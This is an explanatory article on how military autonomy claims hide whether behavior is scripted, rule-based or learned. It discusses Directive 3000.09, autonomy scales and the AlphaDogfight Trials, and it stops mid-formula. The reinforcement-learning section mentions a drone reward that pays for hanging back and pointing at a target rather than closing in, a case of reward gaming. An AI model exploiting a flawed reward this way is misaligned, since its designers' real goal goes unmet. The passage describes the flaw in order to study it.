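# Scripted, Rule-Based and Learned Behavior in Military Autonomy Claims

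## What do scripted, rule-based and learned behavior mean?

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon, vehicle or aircraft to carry out a task without continuous human control. Its software may run through a fixed sequence of actions, apply rules that engineers wrote by hand, or use a model that learned its behavior through training. Armed forces and manufacturers often call a system "autonomous" or "AI-enabled" without disclosing which of these methods it uses. Testers need to know because a faulty rule and a badly trained model fail differently and require different checks.

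The American defense company Anduril issued a typical release about the first flight of the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet for the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. AVweb's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Takes First Flight* quotes Jason Levin, a senior vice president at the company, who wrote that the aircraft "executes a mission plan on its own", handles its flight controls and throttle without human command, and comes back to land when someone pushes a button. Anduril added that nobody was secretly flying the jet by remote control.

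All of this concerns the absence of a pilot. Levin did not explain how the software produces the behavior. His sentence would fit a list of waypoints loaded before takeoff, several thousand lines of if-then rules, or a neural network trained in a simulator.

### One task, built three ways

Suppose a small drone patrols in a straight line at 50 meters per second, and its task is to turn toward any aircraft that approaches. An engineer who expects the visitor from the right, twenty seconds into the flight, could write a timed sequence:

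```
at  0 s:  fly straight
at 20 s:  bank right 45 degrees
at 28 s:  roll level
at 60 s:  return to base
```

Scripted behavior is a fixed sequence of actions, set in advance, that does not depend on what the opponent or target does. For example, a drone flying at 50 meters per second might be scripted to bank right at 45 degrees for eight seconds. It turns about 11 degrees each second, or roughly 90 degrees in total, whether or not another aircraft is there. The turn looks like an interception if an aircraft happens to arrive from the right at that moment, but the drone would turn its tail to one arriving from the left. The drone may still use sensors to make the constant small corrections needed to hold a steady bank in gusty air, but those corrections do not depend on the other aircraft.

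Rule-based behavior consists of actions that hand-written conditions select according to the current situation. The engineer now gives the drone a sensor that measures the range of the other aircraft and its bearing, meaning the angle between the drone's nose and the aircraft, positive to the right:

```
every 0.1 s:
    measure bearing and range
    if nothing detected, or range > 5 km:  fly straight
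    else if bearing >  5 degrees:          bank right 45 degrees
    else if bearing < -5 degrees:          bank left 45 degrees
    else:                                  roll level
```

The drone now turns the correct way from either side. A reviewer can also find a fault by reading these lines. An aircraft directly behind has a bearing close to 180 degrees, where a small sensor error flips the sign. The drone can then rock from one bank to the other without completing either turn. An engineer can fix this by making the software remember which turn it has begun. Conditions that a coding assistant drafted also count as hand-written if they are explicit lines that an engineer can read and change.

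A finite-state machine is the classic way to organize rules with such a memory. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) describes it as a set of states with explicit, event-triggered transitions between them. The drone would have the states "patrol", "turning left", "turning right" and "tracking". It would leave "turning right" only when the other aircraft was within 5 degrees of the nose, so a momentary sensor error could no longer reverse the turn.

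Behavior trees do the same job with a different structure. The software runs through a branching list of checks and actions many times a second. On each pass, called a tick, each branch reports that it is running, has succeeded or has failed. The drone's tree might check for low fuel first, then for an aircraft in range, and fall back on patrolling if neither applies. Because every tick starts from the top, low fuel interrupts a turn already under way. According to *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022), the idea came from computer game programmers, who ran into the drawbacks of large state machines before roboticists did. One of their aims was modularity, which trees provide because a branch only has to report whether it succeeded.

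The choice between behavior trees and finite state machines matters far more to the people who maintain the software than to anyone watching the machine. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) treats them as equivalent in the overall behavior they can produce. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) tested both on a robot that moved around and handled objects, first in simulation and then on a real machine. The robot behaved the same way with either, but the behavior tree became easier to maintain than the state machine as the task grew more complex.

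Not all engineers use "scripted" as it is defined here. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated air combat contest sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It applies the word to opponents that ran a small state machine and therefore reacted to the other aircraft, which makes them rule-based under the definitions used here.

Learned behavior comes from a model whose parameters were set by training and not written by hand. For the drone it has the form

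a = π(s; θ)

where s is what the drone observes: the bearing, range and closing speed of the other aircraft, say, along with the drone's own speed and bank angle. The action a is the bank angle the software commands. The function π is the policy, the mapping from what a system observes to what it does, and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that fix which mapping it is. Hand-written rules are a policy as well. There, a person chose the 5 degrees and the 45 degrees.

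In the learned version π is usually a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic steps. A very small one could be:

```
h = tanh(W1 · s + b1)
a = 45 degrees × tanh(w2 · h + b2)
```

The network multiplies the five observations by a table of weights W1, adds the offsets b1, and applies tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The second line repeats the procedure to produce one bank angle of at most 45 degrees to either side. With sixteen intermediate values in h, the network has 113 parameters, none of which corresponds to an instruction such as "turn right". The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American civil aviation, describes the same difficulty in larger networks, which may contain thousands of weights that engineers cannot trace back to the requirements the aircraft has to meet.

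A behavior can be partly rule-based and partly learned. If an optimization program picked the 5-degree threshold after thousands of simulated flights, the threshold would be learned but the structure of the rules would be hand-written. The same function can also be handled by a different kind of behavior in the next generation of equipment. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns airline pilots when another aircraft comes too close. According to the FAA, designers built the algorithms around scenarios in TCAS versions up to 7.1. Its successor, ACAS X, does the same job with weighted risk models that came out of machine learning.

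### How training sets the parameters

An untrained network starts with more or less random parameters and banks the drone arbitrarily. In supervised learning, engineers collect examples that pair an observation sᵢ with a correct answer aᵢ, such as the bank angle an experienced pilot chose in that situation. They then measure the average error over all N examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (π(sᵢ; θ) − aᵢ)²

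A training program works out how the error L would change if each parameter rose slightly, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many thousands of times. The finished network imitates its examples, including any bad habits of the pilots who supplied them. Image classifiers learn in much the same way, but the correct answer is a label such as "truck" and the error is measured differently.

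Reinforcement learning needs no correct answers. It is training by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The drone flies in a simulator and receives, for instance, one point for every second that its nose stays within 5 degrees of the other aircraft and a penalty of 100 points for hitting the ground. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected total

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, E denotes the average over many flights, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more. The method requires an enormous number of attempts. As DeMay and colleagues point out, it suited simulated dogfights partly because the simulation ran much faster than real time.

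The drone learns the turn from a reward that a person writes, and that reward can contain mistakes. DeMay and colleagues warn that the intermediate rewards experts devise to guide an agent are prone to encouraging behavior the designers never intended. The drone's reward has this flaw. If the simulation ends when the two aircraft meet, the drone earns more by hanging back and pointing its nose at the visitor than by closing in.

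### Frozen models and online learning

When training ends, engineers normally stop changing θ and load the finished network onto the vehicle. This frozen model has the same parameters on its hundredth flight as on its first. It can still look adaptive because its inputs change as the other aircraft moves. In online learning, the system continues to learn and change while it is in use. Two drones that left the factory identical would then come to behave differently as they met different opponents.

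The FAA calls a system whose network is frozen before it enters service "learned AI" and one that keeps learning in service "learning AI". Safety engineers can examine a frozen network before it enters service and then monitor it like other equipment. They can't qualify each version of a system that keeps learning, so the FAA's approach would have to assure the learning process itself, which the agency regards as a research topic.

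Retraining falls between these cases and is easy to confuse with online learning. Developers gather new data, train a new version on the ground and install it as a software update. Gregory Allen wrote in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the research institute CSIS, that a model can perform worse if the operational environment changes and nobody promptly retrains it. Each updated version is still frozen during flight, so a claim that a drone "learns from every mission" could describe software that alters itself in the air or a laboratory that sends out an update every few months.

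A learned system can also be deterministic. The frozen 113-parameter network returns the same bank angle whenever it receives the same five observations. The FAA accordingly places learned AI among "fixed and deterministic algorithms". Chance can enter during training, since two runs from different random starting points usually produce different networks. It can also enter during use, since some policies compute a probability for each action and then draw one at random. But a hand-written rule can contain a random draw too, perhaps to make evasive turns harder to anticipate. A deterministic network can still be hard to predict, because the practical way to find its output for an untested observation is to run it.

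### Autonomy is a separate question from learning

Claims about military systems often merge two questions: how much the machine does without a human, and how its behavior was produced. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is for the teams that test such systems, keeps them apart. Autonomy there means delegating a task to a machine, and AI is a means of accomplishing it. The two questions can have any combination of answers:

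| | Scripted or rule-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without a human | A naval mine that explodes when a passing ship sets off its sensor | A drone whose trained network picks out a vehicle and steers into it without human approval |
| A human decides | A collision warning with hand-written thresholds, which leaves the maneuver to the pilot | An image classifier that marks possible vehicles in video for an analyst |

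The mine needs no trained model, and an old one needs no computer. The classifier may contain millions of trained parameters but cannot act on anything. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, is a more elaborate example of the same category as the mine. CSIS offers it as proof that ordinary software can be enough for a high degree of autonomy. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the radio emissions it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on a match. Its manufacturer openly calls it an autonomous weapon, and it fits the Pentagon's definition because it selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

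The two rows are a simplification because autonomy comes in degrees, and even the labels for human involvement can conflict. In October 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* that the company's new jet had taxied, taken off, maneuvered and landed by itself. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates Northrop Grumman’s Talon prototype as YFQ-48A* calls the same aircraft a "semi-autonomous prototype". Both descriptions may be accurate if the first refers to a single test flight and the second to an aircraft that will work under human direction in combat. Ryan (2026) used both terms in one article, *Northrop Talon Blue Makes First Autonomous Flight*. Settling the disagreement would not show an outsider whether any part of the software was learned.

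"AI-enabled" is somewhat more informative, but it doesn't always mean that a system uses machine learning. The Department of Defense guidebook counts rule-based AI as AI without machine learning. Allen observed that the American military almost always means machine learning when it calls a system AI-enabled, while Russian manufacturers routinely apply the term to automated systems that have none. So the phrase is fair evidence of learning in an American announcement but very weak evidence in a Russian one.

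### One system, several kinds

Even a well-founded claim of learning may apply to only a small part of a machine. A combat drone performs several functions at once, and engineers can build each of them differently:

| Function | Hand-written version | Learned version |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Compare a radar signal with a stored library | Recognize vehicles with a network trained on labeled images |
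| Navigation | Fly a list of waypoints | Steer through a forest with a network trained on camera footage |
| Maneuver | Apply the turn rules above | Follow a policy trained in simulated combat |
| Target selection | Take the nearest object on an approved list | Rank objects with a model trained on past human choices |
| Safety limits | Never descend below 150 meters | Estimate the risk of collision with a trained model |

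A hybrid system combines learned functions with scripted or rule-based ones. Suppose the patrolling drone keeps its hand-written turn rules but gets the bearing from a camera and a trained image network. Its maneuvering is rule-based, and engineers can inspect every line of it. But if the network misclassifies a bird as an aircraft, the rules will turn the drone toward the bird. Engineers may instead let a learned policy fly the drone and add run-time assurance, a separate monitor that overrides a controller when it is about to break a safety limit. The monitor can consist of a few hand-written lines of code even when the policy has millions of parameters.

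Allen illustrated the resulting labeling problem with the F-35 fighter. He asked whether the entire program would be building AI-enabled weapons if its office used machine learning to improve one of the aircraft's many sensors. The question has no good answer for the whole aircraft, but it becomes manageable when asked about a specific function.

Software can change while the airframe stays the same. During a test flight that Shield AI (2026) announced in March 2026, its Hivemind software commanded Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft through patrol and target engagement maneuvers, then control passed back to Northrop's own program, Prism. In *NGC's Talon IQ Flies Shield AI's Hivemind Software* (2026), Northrop Grumman contrasted Hivemind with autopilots that only follow preplanned routes, and credited it with rerouting around moving obstacles and responding to unexpected conditions.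 This is more than Levin disclosed about the YFQ-44A, because it rules out a pure script, which cannot respond to a moving obstacle. The description fits both a behavior tree and a trained network, since either can do so.

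## What do official definitions and autonomy levels say about learning?

The main official categories of weapons don't identify the method behind a weapon's behavior. American policy rests on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version with the same title and number. The directive sorts weapons by how much of the choice of target they leave to an operator. Its definitions are "principally grounded in the role of the human operator", not in how sophisticated the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A weapon that runs on a short set of rules can therefore be in the same category as one that uses a trained model with millions of parameters.

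### Three categories of weapon

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but its operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

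A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator picks, time the shot and steer itself to impact. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, so a drone that hunts for any tank of a given model is autonomous even if a person chose the model.

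Engineers could build a weapon in each category with or without machine learning. Apart from the Harpy, these are invented examples:

| Category | Rule-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The Harpy, which matches radio emissions against a stored library | A drone whose trained image network finds and attacks vehicles of one type |
| Operator-supervised | A ship's gun that fires at anything faster than a set speed on a collision course, unless a sailor stops it | The same gun with a trained network that tells missiles from birds |
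| Semi-autonomous | A missile that homes on the hottest point of the aircraft a pilot chose | A missile whose trained network keeps track of the tank an operator chose |

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. If that AI is a trained network, the American definition puts a learned system in the same category as the Harpy, a design from the early 1990s.

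A weapon's category depends on what a military permits as well as what engineers have built, so it can change while the software stays the same. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to strike, which makes the drones semi-autonomous in effect.

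### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive's main practical effect is to require many autonomous weapons to pass a review twice. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A similar panel must approve it before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its operators intended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

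Four kinds of weapon do not need it:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction on targets
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment

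None of these exemptions depends on how engineers produced the behavior, so whether a weapon needs senior approval doesn't show whether it uses machine learning. A missile with a trained network can skip the review if an operator picks each target, while a new American weapon that worked like the Harpy would have to go through it even without machine learning.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, so an unarmed drone could fly with a learned policy without being subject to these rules. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive also does not cover science and technology work. According to Breaking Defense, this phase includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments, and the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were in it at the time.

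The Pentagon does not disclose how it classifies particular weapons. The directive requires the acquisition chief to ensure that programs document any claim to an exemption, so an official record should exist even for weapons that do not go through the review. But when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the process, a spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on any particular weapon. Congress receives somewhat more information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must report annually through 2029 to the defense committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the law now requires notice of any waiver.

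Officials have also described the directive as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision to fire. Gregory Allen, in his CSIS commentary, called Pelini "simply wrong". Five years later, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defense official as saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". The directive bans no class of weapon. It requires human judgment over the use of force, which a commander can exercise by deciding when and where to release an autonomous weapon.

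### Where learning enters the directive

The directive's definitions and testing rules do not contain the term "machine learning". The 2023 text sets several requirements for "AI capabilities", but it does not define AI, and the Pentagon's testing guidebook counts some rule-based software as AI. So a weapon could come under all of these clauses without containing any trained parameters.

Still, some of the directive's clauses fit learned systems much better than hand-written ones. The technology and data behind a weapon must be, to an appropriate degree, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by" the staff who need to understand it. A reviewer can audit the turn rules of a simple drone by reading them. For a neural network, the developers would have to provide other evidence, perhaps a record of the training images, the results of tests on unusual cases, and a tool that highlights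 which part of a picture led to a classification. The directive ties the requirement to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement but sets no standard for how good an explanation has to be, so program offices have a lot of discretion.

Testers must also confirm that a system's "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". An engineer can reprogram a rule by editing a threshold, but "on new input data" suggests retraining, although that word does not appear. Before fielding, reviewers verify that someone will monitor changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could make the weapon fail. This nearly describes distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. A hand-written rule can also fail under new conditions if its author did not anticipate them.

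The directive's rules on retesting are harder to apply to learning. They refer to "operating states", which the glossary defines as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system, and to a "state transition matrix", which records how the system can move from one state to another. These terms suit a finite-state machine. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that could change the operating state and so require new tests. This reading is sensible, but the example does not come from the directive.

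Suppose a munition has the states "search", "track" and "attack", and its developers retrain the image network that decides when a search has succeeded. The munition keeps the same states and permitted transitions, but it may now attack things it used to ignore. The definition of an operating state is broad enough to include the network's parameters, but a program office could argue that no state has changed. This dispute matters less because a wider clause calls for appropriate checks that critical safety features still work after any change to the system that follows initial operational testing. Retraining is plainly a change, but how much testing it needs remains open, and much of that decision belongs to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

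Retraining can also mean that senior reviewers must review an approved weapon again. A new review is required if the weapon's "system algorithms", missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not explain whether new parameters in an unchanged network amount to a different algorithm. Online learning would make this ambiguity much worse, since the parameters could change during a single flight. The directive does not prohibit online learning, but its testing rules assume that a system stays unchanged long enough to be tested, as a frozen model does.

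### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already had the same basic categories and the same emphasis on human judgment. An amendment in May 2017, which survives in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), updated the policies it cites on matters such as cybersecurity. The 2023 revision made larger changes:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
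|---|---|---|
| Who selects targets | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |
| Artificial intelligence | No mention | Ethical principles, tests of robustness, rapid reprogramming |
| Explanation | Traceable feedback on system status | Transparent feedback, plus explainable technologies and data sources |
| New operating state | Must undergo testing | Undergoes testing as the test director directs |
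| Unexpected behavior | Testers analyze emergent behavior that complex environments cause | Testers analyze emergent behavior, whatever its cause |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Protect crewed platforms and staffed installations; may not select humans | May also protect uncrewed vehicles; may select only equipment |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not select new targets | No separate rule |

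Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The glossary in both versions defines an operator as a person, so removing "human" before "operator" did not let one machine supervise another. The old rule on lost communications disappeared, but the 2023 exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone designed to pick its own targets whenever its radio link failed would have such a mode, so the exemption would not cover it.

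The change to retesting may matter more for learned systems. In 2012 every new or revised operating state had to be tested, and the test director decided only whether the whole system needed another round. Since 2023 the director's instructions have also governed the tests of individual states. The strictness of testing now depends more on who the director is, since a director could focus on the updates most likely to change a weapon's behavior or let a hurried program through with less testing.

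Officials and critics mostly agreed that the revision was modest. Garamone (2023), in the official news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the core of the policy remained the same. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" in remarks to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, also found no radical change, so it considered the new directive an inadequate response to the dangers. For learning, though, the revision was bigger than these verdicts suggest, because it added design and testing duties for AI, which the earlier directive had not mentioned.

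### The update ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. As of December 5, 2026, no updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. An unpublished revision could exist. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice would not go to the press.

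The Pentagon's plans for these weapons have not slowed during the wait. Vincent (2026) reported on December 2, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials want a new four-star headquarters for drones and robotic systems to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027.

The memorandum gives only a few hints about what the new text should contain. Its definition of AI, taken from a statute, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The definition does not require training. The memorandum also requires "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, which is technically difficult for neural networks but nearly trivial for hand-written rules. If the Pentagon added this requirement to the directive and asked for evidence,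 developers of learned systems would have more to prove.

The current directive contains no detailed test procedures. NOTUS reported that it covers neither the use of AI nor specific testing protocols for it, which is too strong given the duties the Pentagon added in 2023. Horowitz told the outlet that he and his colleagues had drafted the text to adapt to new technologies. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expected any AI policy to be out of date within six months.

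Two published proposals for the update would extend the existing categories or make them more precise. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the directive focuses too much on the drone or missile that delivers the strike. In modern war, software above the individual drone may combine sensor feeds, assign targets and decide when to attack. Bondar and Mande would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

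The paper's argument follows the directive's logic, because a decision to strike is just as lethal when a server makes it. The scope of the proposal is unclear, though. One passage would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that only recommends targets to an officer, but the formal definition would exclude that program. The proposal is also meant to integrate AI into the definition of weapons autonomy, but its wording does not mention AI or learning. It would therefore cover a command program that assigned each target to the nearest drone by a hand-written rule as well as one that used a trained model.

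Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, prefers smaller changes. Tan asks how narrowly the Pentagon defines a "specific target group", and imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the drones search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still engaging the group a human selected. The answer could determine whether the swarm counts as semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

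The example also shows how a learned function can make a definition that ignores learning harder to apply. The drones must judge which tanks belonged to the original group, and a trained network might do this from images without anyone being able to state its criterion. A hand-written rule, such as "within two kilometers of the last sighting", would at least let a commander see what counted as "the group". Tan also wants the Pentagon to explain where "agentic" AI belongs, because these systems plan and carry out several steps for a commander and may shape an attack long before any weapon is aimed.

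Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would require the department to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment. The draft would also require the Pentagon to share details of AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS. That provision could reveal more about learning than any of the proposed definitions, because a description of how testers examined a system usually shows what kind of software it runs.

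### Automated and autonomous in Britain and NATO

British doctrine once distinguished automated from autonomous systems in a way much closer to the distinction between rules and learning. The Ministry of Defence's 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft, JDP 0-30.2, defined an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It defined an autonomous system as one that understands higher-level intent and chooses among courses of action to achieve it. Such a system's overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

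The Harpy would be automated under the British definition and autonomous under the American one. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI objected that the British definition differed from those of other governments and recommended changing it to match. The British threshold for autonomy was so high that Britain could promise not to build autonomous weapons and still build machines that most other countries would call autonomous.

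Even so, the British distinction does not reliably separate learned behavior from hand-written behavior. An image network with frozen weights can be deterministic, like an automated system, but nobody can predict its answers by knowing the rules, so it also looks autonomous. A hand-written planning program that searches thousands of possible routes toward a goal can look autonomous too, because it may surprise its own programmers without having learned anything.

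NATO's official terminology describes an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to reach its goals, possibly in unpredictable ways, based on acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of the situation. "Acquired knowledge" might include a library of radar signals that engineers loaded before takeoff, although the phrase suggests training.

More recent British and NATO policy emphasizes the role of people. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the British standard of "appropriate human oversight," from rules dated November 2024, and a NATO principle calling for appropriate judgment and care. These standards resemble the American one and apply to a machine regardless of how its makers produced its behavior.

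### What numbered levels measure

Engineers have also tried to grade autonomy on numbered scales. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known one in 1978, in a study at MIT of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, here in the later form that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave in 2000:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
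| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

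The scale measures how a human and a computer divide a decision. A weapon that proposes a target and waits for approval is at level 5, and one that will fire in ten seconds unless someone objects is at level 6.

Whether a system uses machine learning does not affect its autonomy level, as two generations of airliner collision warning systems show. TCAS uses hand-designed logic and ACAS X uses machine-learned models, but both belong at level 4 because each suggests one action, such as a climb or descent, and leaves the pilot to fly it. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the TCAS maneuver itself. This raises the level of the combined system, even though the logic that picks the maneuver is still hand-designed.

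A working group under the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology began developing Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) in 2003. ALFUS rates a machine on the complexity of its mission and the difficulty of its environment, as well as its independence from humans. Evaluators can summarize the result on a scale from 0, for plain remote control, to 10. If two supply trucks drove without help, one along an empty desert road and the other through a crowded town, they would score the same on human independence, but the desert truck would score much lower on environment.

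A high environment score is some indirect evidence of learning, because programmers find it hard to write rules for recognizing pedestrians, rubble and parked cars. But it is weak evidence that the machine's decisions are learned. A hand-written finite-state machine governed the driving behavior of Junior, the Stanford University car that came second in DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, a race through traffic in a mock town. The car would earn credit under ALFUS for coping with traffic, whichever method its builders had used.

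The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, rejected such scales in its July 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The board argued that levels focus attention on the computer, when designers should consider how the computer and its operator work together. A single level also implies that a vehicle operates the same way throughout a mission, but a drone might navigate without help, require permission to fire, and need close supervision only while landing. The board recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels and have programs record which functions they assign to the human and which to the machine in each phase of a mission.

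This criticism is most convincing against scales that give a whole vehicle a single number. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already answered part of it by applying their scale separately to gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Their scale could show that a drone's image analysis is highly automated while its choice of target is not, but a trained image network would still get the same score as hand-written code doing the same job. The board's record of functions would not show this difference either, unless programs added a column for how engineers built each function.

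## What did the AlphaDogfight Trials show about each kind of behavior?

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, scripted, rule-based and learned aircraft fought in the same simulator, and several of their developers later published how the software worked. Military programs seldom disclose this much. Between September 2019 and August 2020, eight teams developed software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close-range gun fights. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the contest for DARPA and built practice opponents. DARPA intended the trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a larger program that later put learned agents in real aircraft.

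### Four opponents, from a straight line to self-play

APL's opponents covered all three kinds of behavior. DeMay and colleagues, who worked on them, match each one to something a fighter pilot might meet:

| Agent | What it did | Kind of behavior | What it stood for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Flew straight and level at a fixed speed | Scripted | A cruise missile |
| Rosie | Made small changes of altitude and speed at set times | Scripted | An aircraft in a simple turning fight |
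| BUD FSM | Recognized the state of the fight and picked a response | Rule-based | A novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | Followed a policy that it learned through self-play | Learned | An expert pilot |

Rosie maneuvered more than Zombie, but it did so on a timer. Both would have flown the same path whether an enemy was behind them or no other aircraft was present.

Some of the other "basic" agents in Rosie's group did react. For these agents, engineers divided the fight into a few cases by distance and angle, then tuned a fixed command by hand for each. For example, if the opponent was more than 10 miles away and less than 60 degrees off the nose, the agent flew straight at it at maximum speed.

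BUD FSM added a small state machine that chose a strategy. When an opponent closed in from behind, an agent of this type could "flare", slowing sharply so that the pursuer flew past. The agent brakes this way only if an opponent is behind it, so it is rule-based, although APL labeled it "scripted".

Nobody at APL wrote down when AlphaMav0 should brake.

### How an agent learns from copies of itself

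Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent trains against earlier versions of itself. APL's training software kept a library of frozen copies of the agent. The newest version fought opponents from this library until it won often enough, then the software added a copy of it to the library and started training the next version. The software picked opponents with higher Elo ratings, the skill ratings used in chess, more often. The variety of opponents matters because an agent that fights only its latest copy can learn tricks that work only against that copy.

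Self-play gives an agent opponents of the right strength, but it doesn't help the agent score for the first time. To inflict damage, an aircraft had to point its nose almost exactly at its opponent from fairly close range. A network with random parameters hardly ever does this, so it would receive no reward and have nothing to learn from.

One remedy is curriculum learning, which starts with an easier version of the task. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary and one of the eight teams, varied the starting positions to set the difficulty. *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) describes five levels. At the easiest, the agent begins directly behind its opponent and barely has to turn. It then moves on to other attacking positions, neutral ones and defensive ones, and finally starts directly in front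 of its opponent. APL combined a curriculum with self-play, and its software moved the task one step closer to the real fight each time the agent reached the required share of wins.

The other remedy is reward shaping, in which designers add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as turning toward the opponent. This speeds up training, but it can cause the unintended behavior that DeMay and colleagues warned of. It may also prevent the agent from finding a better solution, because the designers have already specified part of one. DeMay and colleagues added that a good curriculum can make shaping unnecessary.

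### What the damage rule rewarded

No agent in the trials pulled a trigger. The simulator inflicted damage automatically whenever one aircraft's nose pointed within 1 degree of the other at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the agent that Lockheed Martin entered and give the damage per second as

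D = (3000 − d) / 2500

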